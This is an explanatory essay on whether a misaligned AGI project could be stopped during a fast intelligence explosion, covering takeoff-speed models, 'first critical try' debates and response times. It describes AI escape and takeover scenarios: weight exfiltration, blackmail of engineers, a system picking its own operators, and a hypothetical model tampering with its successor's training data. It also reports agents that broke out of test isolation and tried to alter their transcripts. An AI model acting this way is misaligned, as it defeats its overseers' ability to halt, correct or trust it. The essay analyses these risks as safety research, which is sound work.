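# Whether a Failed AGI Project Could Be Stopped During a Fast Takeoff

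## What it would mean to stop a failed AGI project

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Takeoff is researchers' term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent. Nobody knows how long it would last. Here, a fast takeoff means one that takes weeks or months, and a slow takeoff means one that takes years.

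A fast takeoff would most plausibly come from AI doing AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, that workforce builds better systems, and the better systems enlarge the workforce again. If the loop overcomes the frictions that slow ordinary research, it could produce an intelligence explosion, in which years of advances arrive within months or less. The paper focuses on software because a company can use an improved program almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automated research are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching that level.

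A failed project is an AGI project whose leading system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. A project can fail in this sense without anyone noticing, even if its system passes every commercial test. The failure is worse if the system is more capable.

To stop a failed AGI project, someone has to notice the fault, decide to act and act effectively. The response time is how long this takes, counted from the first visible sign of the fault. The response has to be complete before the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. People may pass that point without recognising it.

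### What there is to stop

"Stopping" can mean at least four things, and different people hold the means for each.

The simplest kind of stop is to end a training run. Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and for the largest models it can take three months or more. The developer controls the machines and can end the run partway through. But developers can also improve a model after its main training, through further rounds of what the field calls post-training, so a company may cancel its next big run and still end up with a stronger system.

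Withdrawing a system that the company already uses internally is harder, because people depend on it. Developers use new systems in-house before they release them. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, showing that AI's share of approved code there rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. If a company this reliant on AI switches off its best system, it also loses much of its capacity to find out what went wrong. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists such reliance among the ways people could lose control. Once a system is deeply embedded in infrastructure, those in charge may hesitate to shut it down, or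 find that they cannot.

Deleting the original model accomplishes little once a system has spread beyond the company, because anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run it. Amadori and colleagues describe an AI copying itself onto hardware under its own control, or blackmailing engineers into helping it escape. In a partial precedent in 2026, roughly 1,200 agents inside OpenAI, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board and obtained internet access without authorisation. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Discussing the incident, Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure, in networks that are difficult to contain.

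A company that shuts down its own project has no authority over other developers, who use similar methods and may be only months behind. States could agree on limits and verify compliance, and Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare the tools for this now. Amadori and colleagues report the view that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to overpower everyone else, and could then stop all other AI programmes by threat or by force. A failed project cannot count on this, since it would have to rely on the misaligned system itself for enforcement.

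These tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a company is training a model, M4, while its predecessor, M3, writes most of the company's code. On a Monday, engineers discover that M3 has been altering M4's training data in ways nobody asked for. They end the training run within the hour. Withdrawing M3 takes until Thursday, because the build system and half of the monitoring tools run on it and two teams ask for an exemption. On Friday, someone finds in an old network log that M3 copied its own weights to rented servers abroad a week before the engineers discovered the tampering. The company doesn't own those servers or know who pays for them. Meanwhile, a rival five months behind, using much the same methods, continues training.

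This company has carried out a halt, as the term is usually defined, because it has stopped training, internal use and deployment of the system. (A pause is a halt meant to be temporary.) The halt took three days, which is quick for a large organisation. But the copy abroad is still running, and the rival may be about to repeat the failure.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's takeoff speeds

The off switch appears very early in this literature. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though he expected that humans, as a species, would still feel humbled.

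I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, proposed teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he predicted that an "explosive development in science" would follow, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. Because several such machines might come into conflict, he thought it desirable that there should sooner or later be only one, under the United Nations. If the first two arose in America and Russia, he supposed they would decide to connect themselves together.

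*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people would ever need to make. Many quotations omit the condition at the end of Good's sentence, that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

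By 1970 Good had doubts about the switch as well. In a passage quoted in lukeprog's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), he remarked that cutting the power is not so simple, because the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators. It could suggest paying them well, pick older men who had no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. This scenario is slow, since the machine prevents its shutdown by influencing who operates it, perhaps over years. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians.

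*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made speed a central issue. Good had called the explosion unquestionable, but Yudkowsky treated it as an open question whether an AI that puts its gains in ability back into improving itself would gain enough from each round to keep the process going.

He introduced the question with the example of a nuclear reactor, though he said he was not arguing by analogy. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's uranium pile in Chicago became self-sustaining, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the operators shut it down 28 minutes later. The level had doubled fourteen times, growing by a factor of about 16,000, while people who understood the physics stood by with a neutron-absorbing rod. The growth was this slow because fission releases 0.6 per cent of its neutrons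 after a delay. If the pile had reached the same multiplication factor, 1.0006, without the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds, too little time for anyone to move a rod.

Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI would be harder to stop than a nuclear reactor, because uranium bricks do not try to push the control rod back out, whereas economists routinely expect a rational agent to work around an obstacle. For most goals it might have, an AI would do better with more resources and with its goals protected from change, and a halt threatens both. He inferred from this, and from the possible speed of self-improvement, that strategies relying on "humans reacting to and restraining or punishing AIs" would probably fail in the long run, and that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could mostly determine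 what happens afterwards. He stated this in a summary and admitted that the arguments behind it are much more complex. The qualification "in the long run" leaves room for restraint that works for a while, which may be all that a developer needs to find and repair a fault.

A year later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considered what people could do at different takeoff speeds. It defined a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, which leaves time to test approaches one after another, train experts and negotiate treaties. In a moderate takeoff, over months or years, people would have some chance to respond, but only with the institutions and tools they already had. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost," Bostrom wrote, so the outcome would depend entirely on earlier preparation.

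What people now call a fast takeoff, one lasting weeks or months, is mostly what Bostrom called a moderate one. His bleakest remarks concern a takeoff lasting hours. In the moderate case, he saw a real possibility of outside intervention. If intelligence agencies took the prospect seriously, they would probably be watching the most promising private projects, and the host state or a dominant foreign power could nationalise or shut down any project that showed signs of taking off. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likelier than a slow one, which was among the most disputed claims in his book. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* restates his reasoning in ten steps but does not find it persuasive, mainly because it doubts that an AI would soon come to drive most of its own improvement.

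### The argument and what it needs

Assembled from these writings and later ones, the argument runs as follows.

1. The transition to AI that could overpower humanity happens only once, so nobody can correct a failure there by trying again.
2. The takeoff may be fast.
3. The people in a position to act may notice the failure late.
4. The developer may not stop its project even after noticing.
5. States may be unable to stop it from outside.
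6. Rival developers may be unable or unwilling to stop or contain it.
7. Therefore a failed project may pass the point of no return before anyone has stopped it.

The conclusion depends on the failure being irreversible. If people could survive it and try again, there would be no point of no return. Yudkowsky came back to this in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), which opens with a Mars lander that no technician could reach once it had left Earth.

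For a failed project to continue, every party with the power to stop it must also fail to do so. One successful intervention by the developer, a state or a rival is enough, provided that it reaches the copies as well as the original. The developer may fail to stop the project either because it doesn't notice the fault in time or because it notices and carries on, so anyone who relies on the developer has to rule out both. Failing to notice in time is more damaging because it also leaves outsiders unable to act. Much of the relevant evidence, as Chan and colleagues stress, exists only inside the companies.

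The general argument does not depend on a fast takeoff, as Good's story of the hand-picked operators shows. A slow takeoff can end just as badly if nobody ever acts. But speed strengthens the argument, and the narrower claim that there would be too little time does depend on it. Speed shortens the time between the first sign of trouble and the point of no return. A government that needs three months to act has a fair chance in a takeoff of five years but very little in one of ten weeks. Speed also makes it more likely that everyone fails together. Suppose, for illustration, that developer, state and rival each have an even chance of acting too late. If these chances are independent, all three fail in one case out of eight. If they fail for the same reason, lack of time, the probability moves towards one in two.

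It is less clear whether irreversibility itself depends on speed. An older review, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, says that a decisive strategic advantage or a single all-important deployment arguably requires a large jump ahead of the previous trend. It finds the arguments for such a jump unconvincing but considers the question open. On that view, doubts about the jump are also reasons to doubt the one-off transition. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares evidently disagree. Lawfare observes that they spend little time forecasting how quickly AGI may appear and evolve, and are confident of disaster regardless.

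The list also assumes that the project has failed, and much of the disagreement among experts is about whether it would. Amadori and colleagues sort opinion into three doctrines. People who hold the "dominance" doctrine expect rapid progress and overwhelming power for whoever comes first, but believe that the operators will keep their system under control. Those who hold the "extinction" doctrine expect the same progress but no such control. Those who hold the "replacement" doctrine expect wide automation without capabilities that could overturn the existing order, so they see no takeover to prevent. The first two camps hardly disagree about whether a late rescue would be possible. According to Amadori and colleagues, virtually everyone who thinks superintelligence is feasible in the near term also thinks that people could not keep control of it if it arrived before alignment was solved.

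Examining the premises one at a time helps avoid circular reasoning. Yudkowsky complained of discussions in which people argue that an intelligence explosion is no cause for concern because a monitoring regime will prevent it, and then that a failure of the monitoring is no cause for concern because an explosion is impossible.

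## Why the transition is said to happen only once

People who say that humanity gets only one try at superintelligence are usually making three claims. The first is that the shift from AIs that could not overpower humanity to AIs that could will happen only once. The second is that lessons from before the shift may not hold after it, and the third is that nobody could undo a failure that came after it. A person can accept any one of these claims and doubt the rest, and much of the argument among experts comes from treating them as one.

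The claim that the transition happens only once is the easiest to accept. Some AI or group of AIs will be the first able to defeat everyone else if it tried, unless people prevent any from ever gaining that ability. The world would probably not return to having no such AI, because developers would keep these systems and build on them.

Yudkowsky calls this moment the "first critical try", the first time an AI could succeed at taking over, so that humanity's safety depends on it not choosing to. Until then, people can survive even a hostile system because it is too weak to win. The transition may be gradual, because any takeover attempt has some probability of success. A series of models may have steadily better odds, and the developers may never learn which was the first that could have won.

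None of this makes the shift dangerous yet. That depends on whether earlier lessons carry over and whether people could recover from a failure.

### Two space probes and a line of forts

In May 2026 Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which argues mostly from projects that failed where nobody could repair them. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

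The opening example is the Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Engineers had built it to accept new software by radio so that they could fix such faults. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to stop the battery from draining too far, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates. The engineers worked out where the antenna might be pointing and tried to reach the lander there, but never regained contact.

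Yudkowsky argues that the radio link made some of the lander's faults repairable while the link worked, but never made the lander accessible. He compares the link to an aircraft's wings, which hold the aircraft up but do not remove its weight. The means of stopping a failed AI project can fail in the same way. If a fault affects the off switch, the monitoring software or the people watching the project, the developer loses its remedy for every other fault as well. Unlike a mistaken software update, a misaligned AI would also have a reason to disable these controls.

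One reader objected that more care on the ground would have caught the Viking error, which is probably true. But the engineers had six years' experience with the lander and faced no adversary, and they still lost it through an ordinary mistake.

The loss of Mars Observer illustrates how lessons from earlier missions and tests can fail to carry over to a new mission. NASA launched the $813 million probe in September 1992, and it fell silent after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, owned vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics almost perfectly, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leaking in zero gravity. Yudkowsky grants that the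 probe would have failed sooner without the earlier experience. He expects a far larger gap between test and use for superintelligence, partly because researchers understand the inside of today's models much less well than NASA understood space.

His third case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began to build along its borders in 1929. The planners applied the lessons of the First World War, in which such forts would have been very hard to beat. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, giving France time to move troops into position. In May 1940 the German army crossed quickly, with aircraft overhead to protect it from bombers, and France fell without a second chance to extend the forts.

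Yudkowsky uses the war to answer several objections. A country can lose the war only once, even if it can survive losing most of the small engagements within it. A company can likewise go bankrupt only once, however many times it redesigns a shoe. Although the invasion was gradual, with one battalion following another, the French had only days to rebuild their defences and would have needed years.

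Some readers disputed the history, pointing out that the forts were meant to push a German attack north into the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it, and that they did so. This defends the forts but not the plan for the Ardennes, which relied on several days that France turned out not to have.

Another commenter restated all three cases in terms of control theory, the engineering of systems that correct themselves. A system drifts off course at some rate, and a controller corrects it at some rate. On Viking 1 the rate of correction fell to zero. On Mars Observer nobody saw the drift. France misjudged both rates, expecting the Germans to be slower and its own troops to be faster. In these terms, a project becomes irretrievable when a fault develops faster than people can correct it, regardless of how fast either happens in absolute terms.

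Several readers pointed out that Germany, in the Maginot example, also had only one try and won. Both sides in any war get a single attempt, and one of them often succeeds, so having only one attempt does not by itself make failure likely. A misaligned AI would also be making its first bid for power, against opponents it had never fought, and its chances would be better if it could try again after a defeat. The two sides' positions still differ, because people who defeat one attempt and keep building such systems may face another, while a single loss would be permanent for them.

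### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares state the claim about lessons more carefully in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and the book's website expands on it in *A Closer Look at Before and After*. "Before" is the period in which no AI is able to kill everyone or to resist correction. "After" begins once an AI, or a set of AIs, could do so if it preferred to. Developers have to align their systems Before, and the alignment has to hold After, in conditions where they could never test it.

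Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country, after first testing him as mock dictator of a small town. Bob's good behavior in the town is poor evidence of how he would rule the country, because the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up and deny him the job. As a real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which is a different kind of option from abusing pretend powers in front of an audience. Yudkowsky makes the same point elsewhere about money, arguing that lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because the same person can work out which sum is worth stealing.

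Developers could deceive a weaker AI into believing it has a real chance to seize power, see what it does, and train it to refrain. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only systems that aren't smart enough to see through the deception. An AI that is told it has a weapon is also in a different position from one that built the weapon and knows exactly how it works. Developers could instead try to read the system's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. But that prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds work, and the theory would be untested on an AI that could actually seize power. It would also have to apply to successors whose internals may differ from anything the researchers had studied.

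The supplement uses a parable to show how a record of success can mislead. Aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists then discover Newtonian mechanics, which predicts almost everything they can measure, apart from small discrepancies such as one in Mercury's orbit. The theory breaks down near the speed of light, and the delivery fails. To prevent this, a regulator would have had to refuse permission because of Mercury's orbit, despite overwhelming evidence for the theory. The parable is fair to the history of physics, but it sets a very high standard of proof. If a theory as successful as Newton's would not be enough, it is hard to say what evidence from Before ever could be. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they have robust tools and a theory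 that predicts well, but they think AI research has neither.

In an online exchange about the supplement, one alignment researcher objected that nobody would promote Bob straight from the town to the country. The researcher argued that AI systems will do an intern's work first, then a junior employee's, and later manage teams of other systems. A system that secretly wanted power would have to hide it perfectly at every stage, while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expected a series of growing failures instead, and said that people who ignored them all would have missed many chances rather than one. Another participant answered that each failure lets developers improve their monitoring, but that the improved monitoring is only really tested when a system is able to take power.

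The supplement mostly concerns whether lessons carry over. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a plainer reason for the claim that nobody could undo a failure, which is that nobody could unplug an escaped copy of the AI. Adler adds that the damage such a copy could do is a separate question. Copies that can't be retrieved are a disaster only if they can do something terrible, or can grow until they can.

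### When a single try is dangerous

Having only one try is not alarming in itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrated this in 2024 with the example of a bottle of water. Someone who drinks from a new bottle assumes that it contains no deadly poison, and would not survive to learn from the mistake if it did. The first sip is therefore a critical try, but nobody worries about it because the assumption is almost certainly true.

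Carlsmith counts any act that rests on an assumption as a critical try with respect to that assumption if it would be disastrous for the assumption to be false. A small experiment next to a supervolcano is a critical try with respect to the assumption that the experiment will not cause an eruption. Calling an act a critical try therefore doesn't establish how dangerous it is, because the danger also depends on how likely the assumption is to be false.

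Carlsmith also observed that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by practising where mistakes do less harm and conditions are similar enough for the lessons to hold. People fear that, with AI, such practice will be impossible or inadequate, but this doesn't follow from there being only one try.

A developer can also succeed through luck. Suppose it thinks there is a one in ten chance that its new model is secretly hostile, and it goes ahead anyway. If the training method in fact never produces hostile models, any way of going ahead would have been safe, but the developer would still have been reckless.

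Finally, people may be able to avoid some critical tries. Carlsmith thinks they should aim for a world in which no single AI could ever take over, though he expects it to be harder to ensure that several AIs acting together couldn't.

### How much carries over from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, replied to an earlier list of Yudkowsky's arguments in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try, and he thought there was a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist. But he accused Yudkowsky of often moving from the need to succeed on the first critical try to a very different claim, that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand.

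Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot from systems too weak to be dangerous, because they can build small-scale versions of the failures they fear and try out remedies. They can do this even for deception, which Yudkowsky had given as an example of a problem that would not naturally appear in such systems. Christiano granted that researchers who fail to solve deception will not notice the other problems. But he argued that everyone dies anyway in that case, and that if researchers do solve deception, they can go on to study the rest.

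He also doubted that there would be a single large jump from Before to After. Developers keep training their systems as the systems gradually become more capable, and he saw no foreseeable method that would require alignment to survive a sudden jump. He worried more about motivation. Engineers usually fix problems because failures force them to, but a company can probably sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing may force it to solve alignment until it is too late. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but affected the scientific one much less.

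Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, had complained in 2022 that talk of a first critical try plays down what people learn from tries that are not critical. He expanded on this in the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's 2026 essay. He thinks there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that this probability depends on earlier work with weaker systems. That work includes alignment research, strengthening defences in the wider world, and using the weaker AIs for useful labour. It helps more if people have more time for it, if they do it well, and if the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones in relevant ways.

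The essay is partly a response to replies like these. Yudkowsky says it misrepresents him to claim that he wants humanity to learn nothing from earlier AIs. NASA learned a lot from earlier probes, but Mars Observer still failed because what NASA had learned was not enough. As a comparison, one of his defenders said that if someone asks whether this month's sales of paintings will cover the rent, saying that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer the question.

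Several commenters replied that this did not help settle the dispute. Everyone in it now agrees that some lessons carry over and that some are needed, but they disagree about how much carries over and how much is needed, which the essay does not specify. Marks said the essay had not changed his mind, because it made clear that people can prepare for a critical try but left open how much preparation with weaker systems is worth. One reader added that the burden of proof should fall on Yudkowsky, because forecasters rarely find events so new that similar cases are no help.

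The objection is sound. Yudkowsky's examples show that preparation can fall short, but he chose cases where it did. They are as one-sided as a list of successes, such as the moon landings, would be.

A former aerospace engineer in the same discussion gave failure rates for cubesats, which are very small satellites that universities often build. Until about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The share later fell to about a fifth. The engineer attributed the drop mainly to companies that launched many copies of one design, and to builders who could buy parts that had already flown on other satellites. Lessons carried over well because one small satellite in orbit is much like another.

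Another commenter described a case in which lessons from smaller trials would not carry over at all. Suppose people fear that a nuclear bomb of a certain size would set the atmosphere on fire. They gain nothing by testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one two tenths as powerful, and so on, because every test goes well until the one that starts the fire. Small trials make a large one safer only if they can fail on a small scale, for the same reason that the large one would fail.

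AI could resemble either case, depending on the fault. Weak systems that deceive clumsily are like the satellites, because people catch them and learn how the deception arises. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents was also a failure that people could survive and study. A system that behaves well only because it can tell that it would lose a conflict with people is like the bomb. It passes every test that developers can safely run, so they wrongly come to trust it. Nobody has shown which kind of fault will dominate.

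### More than one critical try

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested in the same discussion that people consider "first" and "critical" separately in the phrase "first critical try". A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable, while being a first try is a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit was a first try in nearly every respect. An astronaut who flies to the space station in the eleventh of a series of identical capsules is hardly making a first try at all, even though failure could still be fatal.

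Kokotajlo expects the critical moment with AI to be rather new, for several reasons. Developers combine many improvements at once, test them together at a small scale, and then scale up. The AI may also be able to tell whether it is running the company's research or being tested, and act accordingly. Even a system with no plan to deceive might change its mind, because once thousands of copies are making discoveries and arguing about strategy together, they will encounter ideas that never came up in testing.

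He also thinks there will be several critical tries, because each generation of AI in an intelligence explosion builds the next, and an aligned generation could produce a misaligned successor. The tries would end once the AIs found an alignment method that works reliably for all later generations, but the first systems able to take over may not be clever enough to find one.

The chance of failure rises with the number of critical tries. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of failing at each try, given success so far, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …. Kokotajlo put the chance of success at about two thirds if there were only one critical try and the usual amount of over-optimism. With two such tries, if they were independent, it would be 4/9, so failure would be more likely than not. After adding further problems, such as competition between companies, he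 estimated the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent on present plans. These estimates are personal judgements, not measurements. Lowering the risk with each generation would limit the total. If the risk began at 10 per cent and halved every generation, the total would stay below 19 per cent however many generations followed, whereas a constant risk of 10 per cent would take the total past 50 per cent by the seventh.

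There may be several points at which a failure would be final, and they may come close together. The word "once" is therefore misleading if it suggests that humanity would be safe after a single success.

Kokotajlo sees two ways to make first critical tries less dangerous. Developers could make a try less novel by first running realistic tests that the AI cannot distinguish from real use. They could also make it less critical by adding layers of monitoring and redundancy to limit the damage from a failure. Another commenter hoped that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, would catch some failures early enough to keep them from becoming critical. Someone replied that the company would then continue for fear of its competitors and face the same danger a little later.

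### Deadlines, gradual change and the chance to correct course

If a failure would kill everyone, nobody could undo it. One commenter therefore asked whether the phrase "one try" adds anything to the word "extinction", and proposed test cases, including an incoming asteroid and global warming.

The most helpful reply distinguished a critical try from a deadline. A critical try is one that is likely to prevent further tries. An asteroid that people can reach with rockets sets a deadline. They can send one mission, see how it fails and send another, as many times as their speed and the warning time allow. If their only defence were a shield close to the Earth, they would have one try, however early they built it, because they could not find out whether it worked until the asteroid arrived. The same was true of the Maginot Line. Launching a superintelligence is a critical try because the system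 could prevent its makers from launching a corrected version. A rival about to launch its own may also impose a deadline.

In answer to another question, Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant the simpler point, that a war differs from the daily contest between police and criminals because the loser of a war does not get to try again. How fast conditions change is a separate difficulty.

In an exchange that matters more for stopping a project than any of the analogies, one participant in the thread proposed considering whether a try can be aborted partway. Another answered that an attempt people can abort is not yet critical, because they will abort it if it starts to go wrong. If so, anyone who calls the transition a critical try is assuming that nobody will stop it in time, and can't use the phrase as evidence that nobody could. Whether a project can be stopped has to be settled on other grounds,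 and the answer may change from month to month. The reply is also a little too quick, since people sometimes fail to abort an attempt when they could.

Global warming is gradual, so people can make many attempts to limit it. If a carbon tax is too low, a parliament can raise it, and if one technology works poorly, engineers can try another. There may be exceptions, such as a runaway release of methane that nobody could reverse.

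Gradual change does not always leave room to correct mistakes. A third test case was a programme to engineer more intelligent people. Suppose it went slightly wrong and produced a generation that was brilliant and unusually ruthless. Over several decades these people would rise into positions of power, and some would run the programme itself. They might well prefer the next generation to be like them. Nothing would happen suddenly, and everyone could watch it unfold. Yet the mistake could become permanent, because the people it produced would decide whether to correct it. Good's machine that picks its own operators is a similar case.

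Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book disagreed on this point. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than their earlier writing. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal of her review, she wrote that gradual progress does not guarantee safety, but that the book fails to address a strong argument that it might lead to safety. She suspected the real disagreement was over whether gradual progress implies having more than one chance.

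A slow transition can still end in a failure that nobody can undo, but it gives people time to correct course before the failure is complete. Collier is right that this could be decisive. The time helps only if an early sign reveals the later danger and somebody acts on it. If each correction takes two months, a six-week transition has no room for any, while a four-year transition has room for 24 in a row, so people could get most of them wrong and still recover.

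| | People could recover from a failure | Nobody could undo a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow transition** | People can correct course midway, and can also try again afterwards. Example: a carbon tax that a parliament sets too low and later raises. | People can correct course midway, but get no second try if they don't. Examples: the engineered generation that takes charge of its own programme; a misaligned AI that gains influence over many years. |
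| **Fast transition** | The damage is done before anyone can respond, but people can try again. Example: a cubesat that goes silent within days of launch, after which its builders launch another. | People can neither correct course midway nor try again, so everything depends on earlier preparation. Examples: the German breakthrough in the Ardennes; a misaligned AI that takes over within weeks. |

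## How fast an intelligence explosion could outrun a human response

The length of the transition is among the least settled parts of the argument. Researchers have a model that estimates it, but the estimate depends mainly on one number that nobody has measured well.

### How the loop would speed up

People at an AI company improve its software by thinking of ideas, writing code to test them, running the tests on the company's computers and keeping what works. When AI systems take over part of this work, the company gets more of it done. Some discoveries reduce the computing power each system needs, so the company can run more systems on the same machines. Others make the systems better at research. Either way, the company starts the next round with the equivalent of a larger workforce.

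People still do part of every round, which limits how fast the loop can go. If AI did all of it, the size of the workforce would depend only on software and computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's machines could do the work of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate is based on OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). On one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems do.

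A workforce thousands of times larger would speed up progress by less than that, because researchers duplicate one another's work and tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Computer hardware, farming and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. An intelligence explosion speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

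### The returns to research effort

How fast an intelligence explosion could outrun a human response depends on the returns to research effort, r. This is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. Software efficiency is how much AI work a company gets out of a given amount of computing power.

If r is 1.2, doubling efficiency requires cumulative research effort to grow about 1.78-fold (2^(1/1.2)), so each doubling requires 1.78 times as much new research as the one before. With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling would take 1.78 times as long as the last, so progress would slow. But if AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers the same machines can run, so the next doubling takes only 0.89 times as long (1.78 / 2).

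Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last. For r = 1.9, this is 0.72. At r = 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so the acceleration fades even though AI does all the work.

In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues use a slightly different form of the model, in which efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Here λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the last. Since λ−β equals λ(1−1/r), the two versions agree if λ is 1, meaning that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast.

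The supplement uses a λ of 1.40, rather than 1, and a β of 1.01. These are averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, derived from the history of three subfields of AI research. They imply an r of about 1.39 and a ratio of 0.76, where the simpler formula gives 0.82 for the same r. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas growth models usually assume at most twice as fast.

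Chan and colleagues turn the ratio into a date by assuming that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with the recent trend in training efficiency. They add up nine doublings, each shorter than the last, and find that progress would be more than ten times as fast as today after about 17 months of full automation. A year of today's progress would then take about five weeks. The table gives results for other values.

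| Assumptions | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time from full automation to a tenfold pace | Gain in software efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2, λ = 1 | 0.89 | about 37 months | a million-fold |
| r = 1.39, λ = 1 | 0.82 | about 23 months | about 4,000-fold |
| r = 1.39, λ = 1.40 (Chan and colleagues) | 0.76 | about 17 months | about 370-fold |
| r = 1.9, λ = 1 | 0.72 | about 14 months | about 130-fold |

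The last column shows the rise in efficiency that the model assumes, which is at least a hundredfold. The model also assumes that r stays at its historical level throughout that rise. Because there are physical limits to what a computer can do, r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much room for improvement is left. A low r makes the explosion slower and means that it requires a much larger rise in efficiency.

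The calculation may be too cautious in another respect. It starts from today's pace, but a company that had just automated all its research would have gone from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions, so its first doubling might take much less than 4.5 months.

The estimates of r are uncertain, and Ho and Whitfill warn that the data behind the debate are shakier than most people realise. The central values for the three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which the loop would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each field, which is inaccurate if they defined a field too narrowly or too broadly. Computing power also grew quickly over the same period, so some of the gains credited to software may have come from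 better hardware, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, which would make them too low.

### How much happens during a response

The progress made before a halt equals the response time multiplied by the speed-up. The response times below are illustrative. Two weeks would be quick for a large company, as would 90 days for many governments.

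| Response time | Progress at twice today's pace | Progress at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 weeks' worth | about 4½ months' worth |
| Six weeks | 12 weeks' worth | about 14 months' worth |
| 90 days | 6 months' worth | about 2½ years' worth |

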